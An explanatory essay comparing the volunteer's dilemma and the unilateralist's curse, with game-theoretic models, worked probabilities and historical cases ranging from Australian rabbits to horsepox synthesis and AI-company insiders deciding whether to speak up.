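# The Volunteer's Dilemma and the Unilateralist's Curse: When One Person Is Enough to Act

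## Two group failures when one person is enough

The volunteer's dilemma and the unilateralist's curse are two ways a group can go wrong when any one member can act for everyone. In the dilemma, a useful job goes undone because everyone leaves it to someone else. The curse occurs when one person takes a harmful step in good faith, although everyone else has decided against it.

Suppose the electricity fails along a whole street. The power company will send a crew once one household calls, but calling takes some time and trouble. Each household sees that its neighbours' windows are dark too and assumes that somebody has already called, so nobody does and the lights stay off. This example comes from the writer William Poundstone, and a game theory glossary uses it to introduce the term in its entry *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

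Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists with the opposite problem. While working on an HIV vaccine, they accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the scientists think publishing is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

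The phone call and the conference remark are both one-is-enough actions, meaning that they have their full effect once a single member of the group takes them. A second call doesn't bring the crew any sooner, and a second scientist who makes the same remark reveals nothing new. Most things that groups produce together work differently. Millions of taxpayers fund a police force, for example, and no single taxpayer can create it or bring it down.

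### The volunteer's dilemma

In a volunteer's dilemma, one person can benefit everyone by taking on a burden, but each would rather someone else did it. A household on the dark street would most like a neighbour to ring, but would rather ring than have nobody do so. *The Vexing Volunteer’s Dilemma*, an article on the psychology of volunteering, defines the problem by this ranking, in which the volunteer ends up better off than if no one had stepped forward but worse off than if someone else had.

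The strength of the dilemma depends on how hard it is to volunteer. Runestone Academy's *Another Multiplayer Experiment*, an exercise for a game theory class, includes more than one version of the problem. In one, somebody has to phone the power company. In another, the lines are down in a small mountain community and somebody has to hike three miles through snow. The phone call is so easy that there is barely a dilemma. If the hike were so hard that nobody would make it even to get their own power back, there would be no volunteer's dilemma either.

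Waiting for a neighbour to make the call is a form of free riding, which means enjoying a good that others provide without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates two outcomes: some people produce the good while others benefit without contributing, or nobody contributes and the good isn't produced. The usual free rider reasons that if others contribute, I benefit anyway, and if they don't, my share is too small to matter, so I should keep my money. On the dark street the second step fails, because one call is enough. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann, who introduced the game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), observed that it has no dominant strategy, meaning no choice that is best whatever the others do. A household should call if nobody else will and not call if somebody else will, but it doesn't know what the others will do.

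In such cases, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The street has one such equilibrium for each household, in which only that household rings. That household would lose by not ringing, because the lights would stay off, and any other would lose by adding a call that changes nothing. Every household prefers the equilibria in which another household rings, and nothing in the game determines which household it will be. There is also an equilibrium in which each household rings with a certain probability, which falls as the number of households grows. In theory, the chance that anyone rings falls too. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the first prediction but typically fail to find the second drop.

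Psychologists reached the same problem by observing behaviour. The bystander effect is the finding that people are less likely to help when others who could help are present. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, explained it by diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to act because others could act too. On their account, the blame for doing nothing is also shared, and a witness who cannot see what the others are doing can tell himself that "somebody else must be doing something." The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a 2025 book excerpt in Behavioral Scientist, prefers Diekmann's game to what he calls the "nebulous metaphor of diffusion". He argues that someone who sensibly weighed the consequences would also volunteer less often in a larger group.

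Pinker adds that people can count on others to act only if they think the others know about the job. In his example, a furnace in a block of flats needs a new filter. If the landlord posts a notice, each tenant can hope that another will replace it, but a tenant who believes that only he has been told can't. A neighbour who overhears the landlord telling him, and leaves unnoticed, can safely leave the job to him. Pinker's team tested this on internet users who played merchants in a market. They volunteered for a costly chore when they had heard of it privately, and tended to shirk when they knew that another merchant had also heard of it but was unaware that they had.

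Pluralistic ignorance is a separate obstacle, in which people privately worry but take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Bystander Apathy*, an essay on the same research, lists it beside diffusion of responsibility as one of the two main causes of inaction. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan illustrates it with a room filling with smoke, where everyone glances at the others to see whether there is cause for alarm and meanwhile nobody acts. The households on the dark street do not have this problem, since a blackout is obvious. When the danger is ambiguous, though, pluralistic ignorance can stop a group even if nobody would lose anything by acting, because nobody concludes that action is needed.

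### The unilateralist's curse

Under the unilateralist's curse, a group of well-meaning people takes an action too often when any one of them can take it alone, because the person who overrates it most decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues show this with a simple model in which several people each estimate an action's value to everybody, with some error, and each acts if her own estimate is positive. When the action is clearly harmful, most of them will probably see that, but it is still taken if one person overestimates its value by a wide enough margin. A larger group is more likely to include such a person.

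Nobody in this account is selfish or biased towards action, and people's estimates of the value of acting are too low as often as too high. The bias appears only in what the group does, because one person with a high estimate is enough to act and no number of people with low estimates can stop them. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives an example in which an organisation, acting alone, politicises the topic of digital minds (AI systems that might have minds of their own) and damages the cause it meant to serve. The organisation was the most optimistic of many, though it had the same goals as the others and was no more prone to error.

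The name echoes the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder privately estimates an item's worth from partial information, and the one who overestimates it most bids highest, so the winner tends to overpay. Bidders who know this can protect themselves by bidding less, as Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. Unlike a bidder, who acts in his own interest and pays for his own mistake, the unilateralist means to serve everyone, and everyone lives with the result. Armstrong gives the example of cooling the planet by pumping sulphates into the stratosphere. He argues that if most cities could afford to do it, somebody almost certainly would, even if most of the world thought it a terrible idea.

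In the laboratory case, the action is telling people something true that could cause harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal germ is an obvious example. A general idea can be hazardous even without details, and so can the knowledge that something is possible. Drawing attention to published facts can also make them more harmful, because it shows an adversary with countless options where to look. Secrets of this kind are especially vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse because one person can release them and nobody can take them back. Discussing the decision first is also harder than usual because, as Bostrom and colleagues observe, sharing the information may be the very step in dispute.

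### Opposite results, different causes

The dilemma yields too little action and the curse too much, so advice that helps with one makes the other worse. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, by which people able to act alone should become less ready to do so until the curse's bias is gone. One way to follow it is to set a higher bar for how good an action must seem before taking it. A higher bar keeps the scientist from presenting the virus at the conference, but it also gives a household one more reason not to call the repair crew. Under the contrary rule, never to count on someone else, the household calls the crew, but the scientist also presents the virus. Bostrom and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that their principle would worsen the bias in a group that already leans against acting alone.

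The two failures have different causes. The dilemma arises because acting is a burden. All the households agree that a call would be good, so better information about the merits of electricity would not help them, but they would have no reason to wait if calling were no burden. The curse arises because people misjudge the value of acting. The scientist may lose nothing by making his remark, but he misjudges what it will do, and removing any burden of speaking would not correct that error.

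The first of two practical differences is what happens when too many people act. *The Vexing Volunteer's Dilemma* warns of "overvolunteering", but if ten households all call the company, the lights still come back on and only nine calls are wasted. Under the curse, one person acting is enough to cause harm.

The two failures also differ in how much talking helps. Diekmann concluded that his game has a definitive answer to what a rational person should do only when the players can communicate freely. Neighbours who can talk can agree on who will ring. The scientists may share everything they know and still disagree, and the most optimistic of them is then still free to act.

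### When any one person can block

The unilateralist's curse has a reversed form, which is easy to confuse with the volunteer's dilemma because both end in inaction. It arises when an action needs everyone's cooperation, so any one person can prevent it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld promised to release the dead god Baldr if all things, living and dead, would weep for him. All did except the giantess Þökk, so Baldr was not released. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest presumably explains some vetoes, but others may reflect an honest judgment that a resolution would do harm. For example, the United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would impede peace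 talks.

When any member of a group can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides for everyone, just as the most optimistic member does when anyone can launch it. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two cases as formally the same problem with the sign reversed. Armstrong recommends that people who can each launch a project lower their estimate of its benefit, and that people who can each block one raise their estimate.

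The dark street is different. A household that doesn't call blocks nothing, since any neighbour still can, and the street stays dark only if every household holds back, whereas Baldr stays dead if even one mourner does. The reasons for holding back also differ. The blocker in the model thinks the action is bad and may be mistaken, while the silent household wants the call made but would prefer that someone else make it. Persuading that household that the call is worthwhile wouldn't help, because it already agrees. It needs an easier way to call, or a reason to believe that nobody else will.

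### Why both can arise inside an AI company

An insider, meaning a current or former employee, contractor or tester who knows things about an AI company that the public does not, can face either problem. Suppose a dozen insiders have seen a worrying test result. Anyone who raises an alarm, that is, states that something is dangerous, with or without evidence, may lose a job and friends. All twelve might be relieved if a colleague did it, which makes this a volunteer's dilemma. But they may also be unsure whether speaking would do good, especially if it involved disclosure, the release of non-public facts to someone not previously entitled to them. The result might be a false positive, or the details might show others how to do something dangerous. Then the one who speaks may simply be the one who has most overrated the benefit, which is the unilateralist's curse. Colleagues' silence looks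 much the same in either case, so an insider can't easily tell from it which problem the group faces. Armstrong singled out future AI as a field where the curse deserves particular attention, because it is a new, under-regulated technology with a small chance of extreme harm.

Writers on these problems give four kinds of advice to someone who can act alone. The first is to hold back, following the principle of conformity, because colleagues who kept quiet may have judged better. The second is to step forward. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and criticizes people's tendency to cite the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. The third is to treat both problems as one decision. An action that needs only one person makes a difference only if nobody else takes it, so *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* recommends that each person suppose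 nobody else will act and ask what that would imply about the action's value. The fourth is to change the channels through which warnings travel, so that speaking up is less burdensome and the decision to publish no longer rests with whoever is boldest.

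## Why one person should hesitate to act against the group

The case for holding back rests on the model by Bostrom and colleagues. In this model, each of N people can act alone, and each does so if her estimate of the action's value is positive. The action's true value to everybody is V*, which is negative if the action would do more harm than good. Each estimate equals V* plus a random error. The errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

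### The chance that somebody goes ahead

If the action is harmful, a person favours it only when her error is large enough to lift a negative value above zero. The function F gives the probability that an error stays below a given size. A person therefore holds back, as she should, with probability F(−V*), and all N people hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is the remainder:

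P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose that V* is −1 and that the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero in which about two thirds of errors fall between −1 and 1. F(1) is about 0.84, so a person deciding alone makes the mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50% with four people, 58% with five, and 82% with ten, even though each person is still right 84% of the time.

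The chance also depends on how bad the action is. If V* is −0.5, there is an 84% chance that at least one of five people will go ahead. If V* is −2, the chance is 11%. The model therefore predicts that someone is much more likely to take a mildly harmful action than a terrible one, provided that people judge both equally accurately.

These results don't depend on people being selfish or inclined to act, and the problem remains even if people lean towards caution. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier draft of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the chance of a wrongful action approaches certainty as the group grows. The only exception is when errors have a maximum size and the action is so bad that no possible error could make it look good. General pessimism may offset the curse in a medium-sized group, but adding people will still raise the risk.

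Independence matters more, because if all five people had relied on the same faulty report, they would all make the same mistake, and the group would be no more likely to go wrong than a single person. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the result also depends on people acting on their first estimate without allowing for the curse, which most people seem to do. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* cites evidence that people in fields from medicine and law to AI research reason in ways that lead to the curse.

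### Pooling information and deferring to the group

Under the principle of conformity, a group whose members all follow the same policy should on average act neither too often nor too seldom. The principle doesn't specify how to achieve this. Members can pool what they know or defer to the group. Without any contact, each can also set a higher threshold for acting by considering what it would mean if their decision turned out to be decisive.

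Pooling judgments works because the members' errors partly cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, holds that a group's judgment improves with size if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are unrelated. But the highest estimate in the group tends to move further above the truth as the group grows. When anyone can act alone, the member with the highest estimate decides, and the group's more accurate pooled judgment goes unused.

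Even a quick check with others helps. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* uses the example of ten organisations that each judge a tricky proposal correctly 90% of the time, so the chance that all ten get it right is only about 35%. If each had its own staff and then outsiders attack its reasoning, and this cut the error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance would rise to about 74%. The essay also suggests that anyone with a bold idea should ask whether others have already had it and, if so, why none of them acted on it.

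Talking is not always possible, because people who could all take the same action may not know of each other, and those who do talk may still disagree. For such cases Bostrom and colleagues propose deference, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A scientist who defers does not publish, though she may still believe that the group is wrong about publication.

One deliberately silly rule for avoiding the unilateralist's curse is to let the tallest person who could act decide for the group. This would lift the curse, because the tallest person is no more likely to be an optimist than anyone else. But it would leave the group exposed to that person's mistakes, and nobody would accept it. A more realistic rule is to defer to existing laws and customs when they discourage acting alone. In the early 2000s, for example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information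 prone to misuse, after two studies that some thought could help makers of biological weapons. But institutions can be biased, and national laws do little when any country could act, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

Where no suitable institution exists, people can create a procedure. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. People can also hold a majority vote, or each person can imagine the vote and act only if she thinks most of the others would approve. The imagined vote is less reliable because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but it still restrains someone who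 knows she is optimistic.

The rules differ in how often they lead to each kind of mistake. The figures below are for five people with standard normal errors, facing an action that is either harmful or beneficial by the same amount.

| Who decides | Harmful action (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good action (V* = +1) never happens |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| The tallest person | 16% | 16% |
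| A majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| The average of all five estimates | 1% | 1% |

The tallest-decides rule prevents many harmful actions but also stops some good ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it still cuts total errors from 58% to 32%. Voting and averaging do much better on both counts, so the case for restraint is strongest when the alternative to acting alone is a real vote or discussion. Simply staying silent brings none of that benefit.

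### Rabbits, bombs and viruses

On Christmas Day 1859, a ship reached Melbourne with 24 rabbits for Thomas Austin, a settler who wanted to hunt them on his estate. He reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm". Six years later he said he had killed 20,000 on the estate. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) analysed the DNA of 62 rabbits from the Australian mainland and found that 57 belonged to one genetic group, spread over thousands of kilometres, which they traced to Austin's release. Rabbits now cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year.

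Bostrom and colleagues offer Austin's release of rabbits in Australia as a clear case of acting alone with a bad result. The damage is beyond dispute, but the case fits the model less well in another respect, because Austin wasn't overruling a cautious majority. Settlers had been bringing rabbits to Australia since 1788, and for 70 years the animals either died out or stayed near where people had released them. Austin was doing roughly what these settlers had done without disaster, although Bostrom and colleagues write that many people were in a position to introduce rabbits, which suggests that the others had refrained. The earlier rabbits were mostly domestic, while Austin's had wild ancestry, which Alves and colleagues think made them better suited to the country.

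The hydrogen bomb article is closer to the model. Howard Morland, an American journalist, believed that secrecy kept citizens from debating nuclear weapons. He spent two years working out the bomb's design, largely from public sources, and took it to *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine. In 1979 the government won an injunction against the article, one of the few in American history to stop a publication, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. But the injunction achieved little because other publishers remained free to print the secret, and the government dropped the case after a college newspaper published a different account of it.

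Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace* (2008), gives some evidence on both sides. Many of Morland's own allies in the anti-nuclear movement thought the article was rash and unhelpful, and a former arms control official argued that it increased neither public scrutiny nor pressure for disarmament. But no new country developed hydrogen bombs during the rest of the Cold War, except possibly Israel. Building them also required fission bombs, materials and a large, experienced staff, which the design alone didn't supply. The article seems to have done less good than Morland expected and less harm than the government feared.

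In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to tell nobody, as others who made the same discovery may also have done. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Both errors made speaking look better than it was, as one would expect from the model for the person who speaks first. He may still have been right to speak, given what he knew in 1939.

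Some biologists may have withheld dangerous results similar to those that others published. In 2001 Australian researchers seeking a way to control mice reported that adding one gene to mousepox produced a virus that killed even vaccinated animals. This raised the concern that the same change might help smallpox, a related virus, escape its vaccine. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes stories that then circulated of other researchers who had obtained alarming results, thrown out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, the public learned of such work only from the people least worried about revealing it. Yet some experts thought the mousepox paper was useful, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs.

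In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) applied the curse by name to a later experiment, arguing that if one scientist in 100 pursues research that ought to be left alone, the consequences could in theory be unconscionable. By the formula, if 100 scientists each have even a 1% chance of misjudging a harmful project, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 63%.

Ryan Noyce and David Evans at the University of Alberta ran the experiment, assembling horsepox from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Horsepox doesn't cause disease in people, but it is a relative of smallpox. The drug company Tonix paid for the work, and its chief hoped for a safer smallpox vaccine (Michigan Public, 2018). Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). Those journals may have rejected it for reasons unrelated to security. Still, an author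 can keep submitting until one journal accepts, so a paper that most editors would refuse can still appear. Tonix had already announced in March 2017, months before the paper was published, that the synthesis had worked.

Whether publication did harm is still disputed. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that it made creating smallpox from scratch technically easier. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* found the claimed benefits weaker than they appeared, and objected that a private company could sponsor such work without any oversight of its possible misuse. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, accepted that any method for assembling horsepox could also serve for smallpox, but replied that synthetic biology had already weakened the protection that comes from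 locking up virus stocks, as the earlier reconstruction of poliovirus had shown. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis* concluded that the paper would mainly help highly experienced people, who would still need extra time and money to make smallpox. The case shows how one team can settle a question for everyone, though it is an example of a mistake only if the critics are right about the harm.

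The dispute did little to establish a norm. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) wrote in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that "no one seemed to take note."

### The objection from history

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the most awkward objection to the principle of conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, so it is far from clear that the world would have been better off if everyone had followed the principle. In their 2013 draft, they describe as "embarrassing" the implication that Galileo, on a plain reading of the principle, should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun.

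Their other example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to the documents presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the result might change if the vote included people outside the government, many of whom would have wanted the documents released.

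Much then depends on who gets to vote. People unable to act should arguably be included because they have to live with the result. Leaving them out may also bias the vote towards action, since people who thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Others should arguably be excluded. If four countries agree to accept a vote on cooling the planet and a fifth intends to go ahead regardless, it seems unfair to let the fifth influence the others.

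Secrets are harder to handle because outsiders can't judge whether to release information they haven't seen, and showing it to them would release it. The 2013 draft suggests imagining how they would vote if they knew. This would allow Ellsberg's leak, but it also weakens the rule, since someone set on acting can usually imagine a public that would approve. The rule restrains people much more when they have to ask real people, even if only a few.

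*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites the historical record, including Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, as a reason to reject a general rule of conformity. It argues that such a rule would add to the many things that already discourage people from acting alone: the wish to fit in, loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding a better way. The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but holds that people already understand the dangers there. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to the specific harm it would do.

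Famous successes are weak evidence of how often acting alone turns out well. Bostrom and colleagues observe that history may remember the successes better than the failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. Some of the famous cases don't fit the model, in which everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about how to get it. A commenter on the essay points out that many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that a leak would be harmful. Another commenter notes that a majority is also poor evidence when its members all take their opinions from one leader, because it then amounts to a single judgment. The case for deferring to colleagues therefore depends on how good their reasons were for holding back.

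Suppose, though, that acting alone has done more good than harm. The 2013 draft offers two explanations, which lead to different advice. One is that humanity was lucky. It may in effect have made one long bet on science and innovation and happened to win, as a gambler can win on an irrational bet. In that case people should still adopt the principle from now on. The other explanation is that past societies were far too deferential, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. If that deference persists, removing only the curse could make matters worse.

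Bostrom and colleagues think that the bias against independent thought may now be weak or gone in science, where originality wins prizes. That is plausible for a researcher deciding whether to publish, since publication advances a career, but much less plausible for an official deciding whether to leak, or for anyone whose employer can punish her for speaking.

### Where restraint matters most

Armstrong accepts the mathematics but argues that in many fields institutions already catch the optimists' mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of development, even if rival researchers would drop it, because later stages exist to detect such problems. Markets likewise benefit from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people consider worthless. Most of these entrepreneurs fail, but society gains from the few who are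 right.

He names three situations in which this protection is weak. The first is tail risk, a small chance of an extremely bad outcome. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous in the laboratory defended their work with internal reviews and appeals to the value of knowledge, which had developed for ordinary research. Disasters are also so rare that people have little data and must rely on theoretical models, so their estimates differ widely. These larger errors undermine the reassuring result for terrible actions. With V* at −2, doubling the typical size of the errors raises the chance that at least one of five people goes ahead from 11% to 58%.

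The second situation is weak regulation. Governments in the 1920s were unable to control pollution, so nothing was likely to stop leaded petrol once its designers had decided to go ahead. The third is new technology, for which effective rules seldom exist in advance. A large company can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may find it hard to withdraw later. They can correct a small company's mistake more easily.

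Even when the stakes are high, holding back can do harm. In 2013 scientists described what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, but this also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, they found that the claim about antitoxins was wrong. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. They still advise caution when the degree of danger is uncertain, because underestimating a serious hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

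The model's most important omission is that acting can harm the person who acts. Without that risk, the table shows that five people all miss a good action only about once in 10,000 times, which supports Bostrom and colleagues' view that there is "no problem for positive initiatives". Suppose instead that whoever acts is likely to lose her job, and that this deters everyone whose estimate of the action's value is below 2. Each of the five then takes the good action with a probability of only 16%, and there is a 42% chance that none of them does, even if nobody is waiting for a colleague to go first. The same deterrent cuts the chance of the harmful action from 58% to less than 1%. In such a group, the fear of losing a job already prevents most of the harmful actions that the principle of conformity is meant to prevent, so following the principle as well would mostly prevent good actions.

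## Why one person should not wait for someone else

Fear of losing a job can keep people silent even when none of them is counting on a colleague to speak up. People may also keep silent, as in Diekmann's 1985 game, because each hopes that somebody else will speak up and bear the consequences. The game also gives a reason not to wait, because on average a person who waits does no better than one who steps forward, and nobody may act.

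In the game, each of N people decides whether to volunteer without knowing what the others will do. If at least one volunteers, everyone gains b; otherwise, everyone gets nothing. Each volunteer loses c, which is less than b, so a person on her own would always volunteer.

### The chance that nobody acts

Nothing in the game determines who should volunteer, so game theorists usually look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone follows the same rule. In this equilibrium, each person volunteers with some probability between zero and one, because if everyone always volunteered or never did, anyone would gain by doing the opposite. This is stable only if volunteering and holding back are equally good on average.

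Let q be the probability that a person holds back. A volunteer gets b − c whatever the others do. Someone who holds back gets b unless all N − 1 others hold back too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). The two choices are equally good when

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), or q^(N−1) = c/b

Each person therefore volunteers with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N hold back is q^N, which gives

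chance that nobody volunteers = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

Suppose the benefit is worth 10 to each person and volunteering costs 2, so that c/b is 0.2. With two people, each volunteers 80% of the time, and the chance that nobody does is 4%. With ten, each volunteers only 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody does is 17%. As the group grows further, this chance rises towards 20% but never reaches it. Most of the increase happens while the group is small, and with five people the chance is already 13%.

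The limit is 20% because each person is willing to take a chance on the others only if the probability that the others all hold back is exactly c/b. A larger group has more possible volunteers, but each is less likely to volunteer, so the average number of volunteers is about 1.6 in both a pair and a group of a hundred. That average includes cases where several people duplicate each other's effort and cases where nobody volunteers.

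This is a wasteful way to run a group. Each person gets 8 on average, exactly what she would get by volunteering for certain. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, note that this payoff doesn't depend on the size of the group. In a group of ten, nine people could have had the benefit without volunteering, but failures and duplicated effort cancel out that gain. The group gets an average total of 80, compared with 98 if exactly one person volunteered. It would also get 80 if all ten volunteered, with no risk of failure.

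### Why strangers can't settle on one volunteer

Diekmann (1993) observes in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* that the equilibria with exactly one volunteer are best for the group, but that people usually can't reach them without coordination. Strangers in the same position have the same reasons, so if "somebody has to do it, so I will" or "somebody else will do it" convinces one of them, it should convince all of them. Something has to set one person apart, such as an agreement, a rota or a job title. Nöldeke and Peña accept that people who deal with each other repeatedly can also go by what happened before. For example, neighbours may expect the household that rang the power company last time to ring again.

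Habits of this kind don't necessarily lead the right person to volunteer. In *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, Myatt and Wallace studied how a group moves among equilibria in which one person volunteers, as its members revise their choices over time. They found that the job may fall to someone who finds it relatively burdensome, rather than to the person it would burden least.

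For people who can't talk, Diekmann considered superrationality, the idea that people who reason alike should each adopt the rule that would be best if they all adopted it. In this game, that rule is to volunteer with probability 1 − (c/(Nb))^(1/(N−1)). Ten people who followed it would each volunteer 35% of the time, fail as a group only 1.3% of the time, and get an average of about 9.2 each instead of 8. But the rule isn't an equilibrium. If nine people follow it, there is only a 2% chance that none of them volunteers, so a selfish tenth person who doesn't volunteer saves 2 and takes an expected loss of only 0.2.

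### What concern for others changes

That temptation disappears if people care about each other enough to count the whole group's gain, Nb, when deciding whether to volunteer. The ratio c/b in the formulas then becomes c/(Nb), and the equilibrium for ten people is the rule just described, with each volunteering 35% of the time and a failure rate of about 1.3%. This is also the best that ten people can do if all must use the same probability, because volunteering even more often would lose more to duplicated effort than it gained from fewer failures.

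| Group size | Selfish: each volunteers | Selfish: nobody does | Altruistic: each volunteers | Altruistic: nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 55% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 35% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 6% | 0.2% |

Adding people to a selfish group always makes failure more likely, but among altruists the chance of failure peaks at about 1.8% in a group of four and then falls, because a larger group also has more people who stand to gain.

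By the same calculation, an altruist should act if the chance that everybody else will hold back is greater than c/(Nb), which is 2% for ten people. She should therefore leave the job to others only if she is at least 98% sure that one of them will do it. The threshold is lower if the benefit also reaches people who can't act themselves. If a thousand people each gain 10, it falls to 0.02%.

Much of the dilemma therefore comes from private cost, which the model of the unilateralist's curse does not include. In a group of ten, people who count everyone's gain behave as they would if the cost of volunteering were 0.2 instead of 2.

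Altruists, though, help the group only if they are common enough. Hindriks and Pancs (2002), in *Free Riding on Altruism and Group Size*, studied groups in which some people always volunteer and the rest are selfish. They found that the selfish members cut back by as much as the altruists add, so the group does no better unless altruists are so common that selfish people stop volunteering altogether. Suppose that each of the ten people has a 10% chance of being an altruist. The selfish ones then reduce their probability of volunteering from 16% to about 7%, and the group still fails 17% of the time. If the chance of being an altruist is 30%, selfish people stop volunteering, the failure rate drops to about 3%, and larger groups do better than small ones.

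Even people who care about the result can have a reason to wait for someone else. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, distinguish people who want to be the one who helps from "last-resort" altruists, who will help if nobody else does but would rather someone else did. They estimated that between 15% and 36% of their experimental subjects were in the first group, depending on what helping cost and whether helpers got public recognition. In the biological model in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (2009), larger groups can remain less likely to produce the shared benefit even when their members are closely related.

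### When acting is easier for some than for others

People seldom face the same cost. A household with a charged phone can call the power company more easily than one without, so it seems obvious that it should be the one to call. The symmetric game assumes equal costs and benefits, so Diekmann analyzed a version in which they differ. In its mixed equilibrium, each person again volunteers with some probability, but strangely, when the benefits are equal, people with higher costs are more likely to volunteer.

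Suppose two people each gain 100 if either acts, and acting costs one of them 10 and the other 50. The low-cost person will wait only if she is at least 90% sure that the other will act, while the high-cost person needs to be only 50% sure. In the mixed equilibrium, the high-cost person therefore volunteers 90% of the time and the low-cost person 50% of the time. Diekmann illustrates this with three bystanders watching someone drown. Only one of them can swim, yet in the mixed equilibrium the two non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer.

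He doubted that anyone behaves like this, and his own experiment with pairs of students supported his doubt. With the costs just described, 95% of the low-cost players volunteered and only 19% of the high-cost players did, though results in groups of five were less clear. The economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "prominent solution" fits the pairs much better. When people can't talk, they look for an outcome that stands out to all of them, and the swimmer stands out. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's formal theory of how players choose among equilibria also leads to the one in which the person with the lowest cost acts.

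The swimmer therefore has an extra reason not to wait. The others can see that the rescue is easier for her and are probably relying on her, so she has little reason to expect one of them to jump in. This reasoning applies only if the others know about the difference. An engineer who has secretly accepted another job may risk the least by raising an alarm about her present employer, but colleagues who don't know about the new job have no reason to leave it to her.

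### Waiting for someone to go first

In Diekmann's original game, everyone chooses once, at the same time. In real life, people can often wait to see whether someone else will act. The job may eventually get done, but everyone suffers in the meantime. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) gives the example of parents lying awake, each hoping the other will get up to quiet the baby. Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition.

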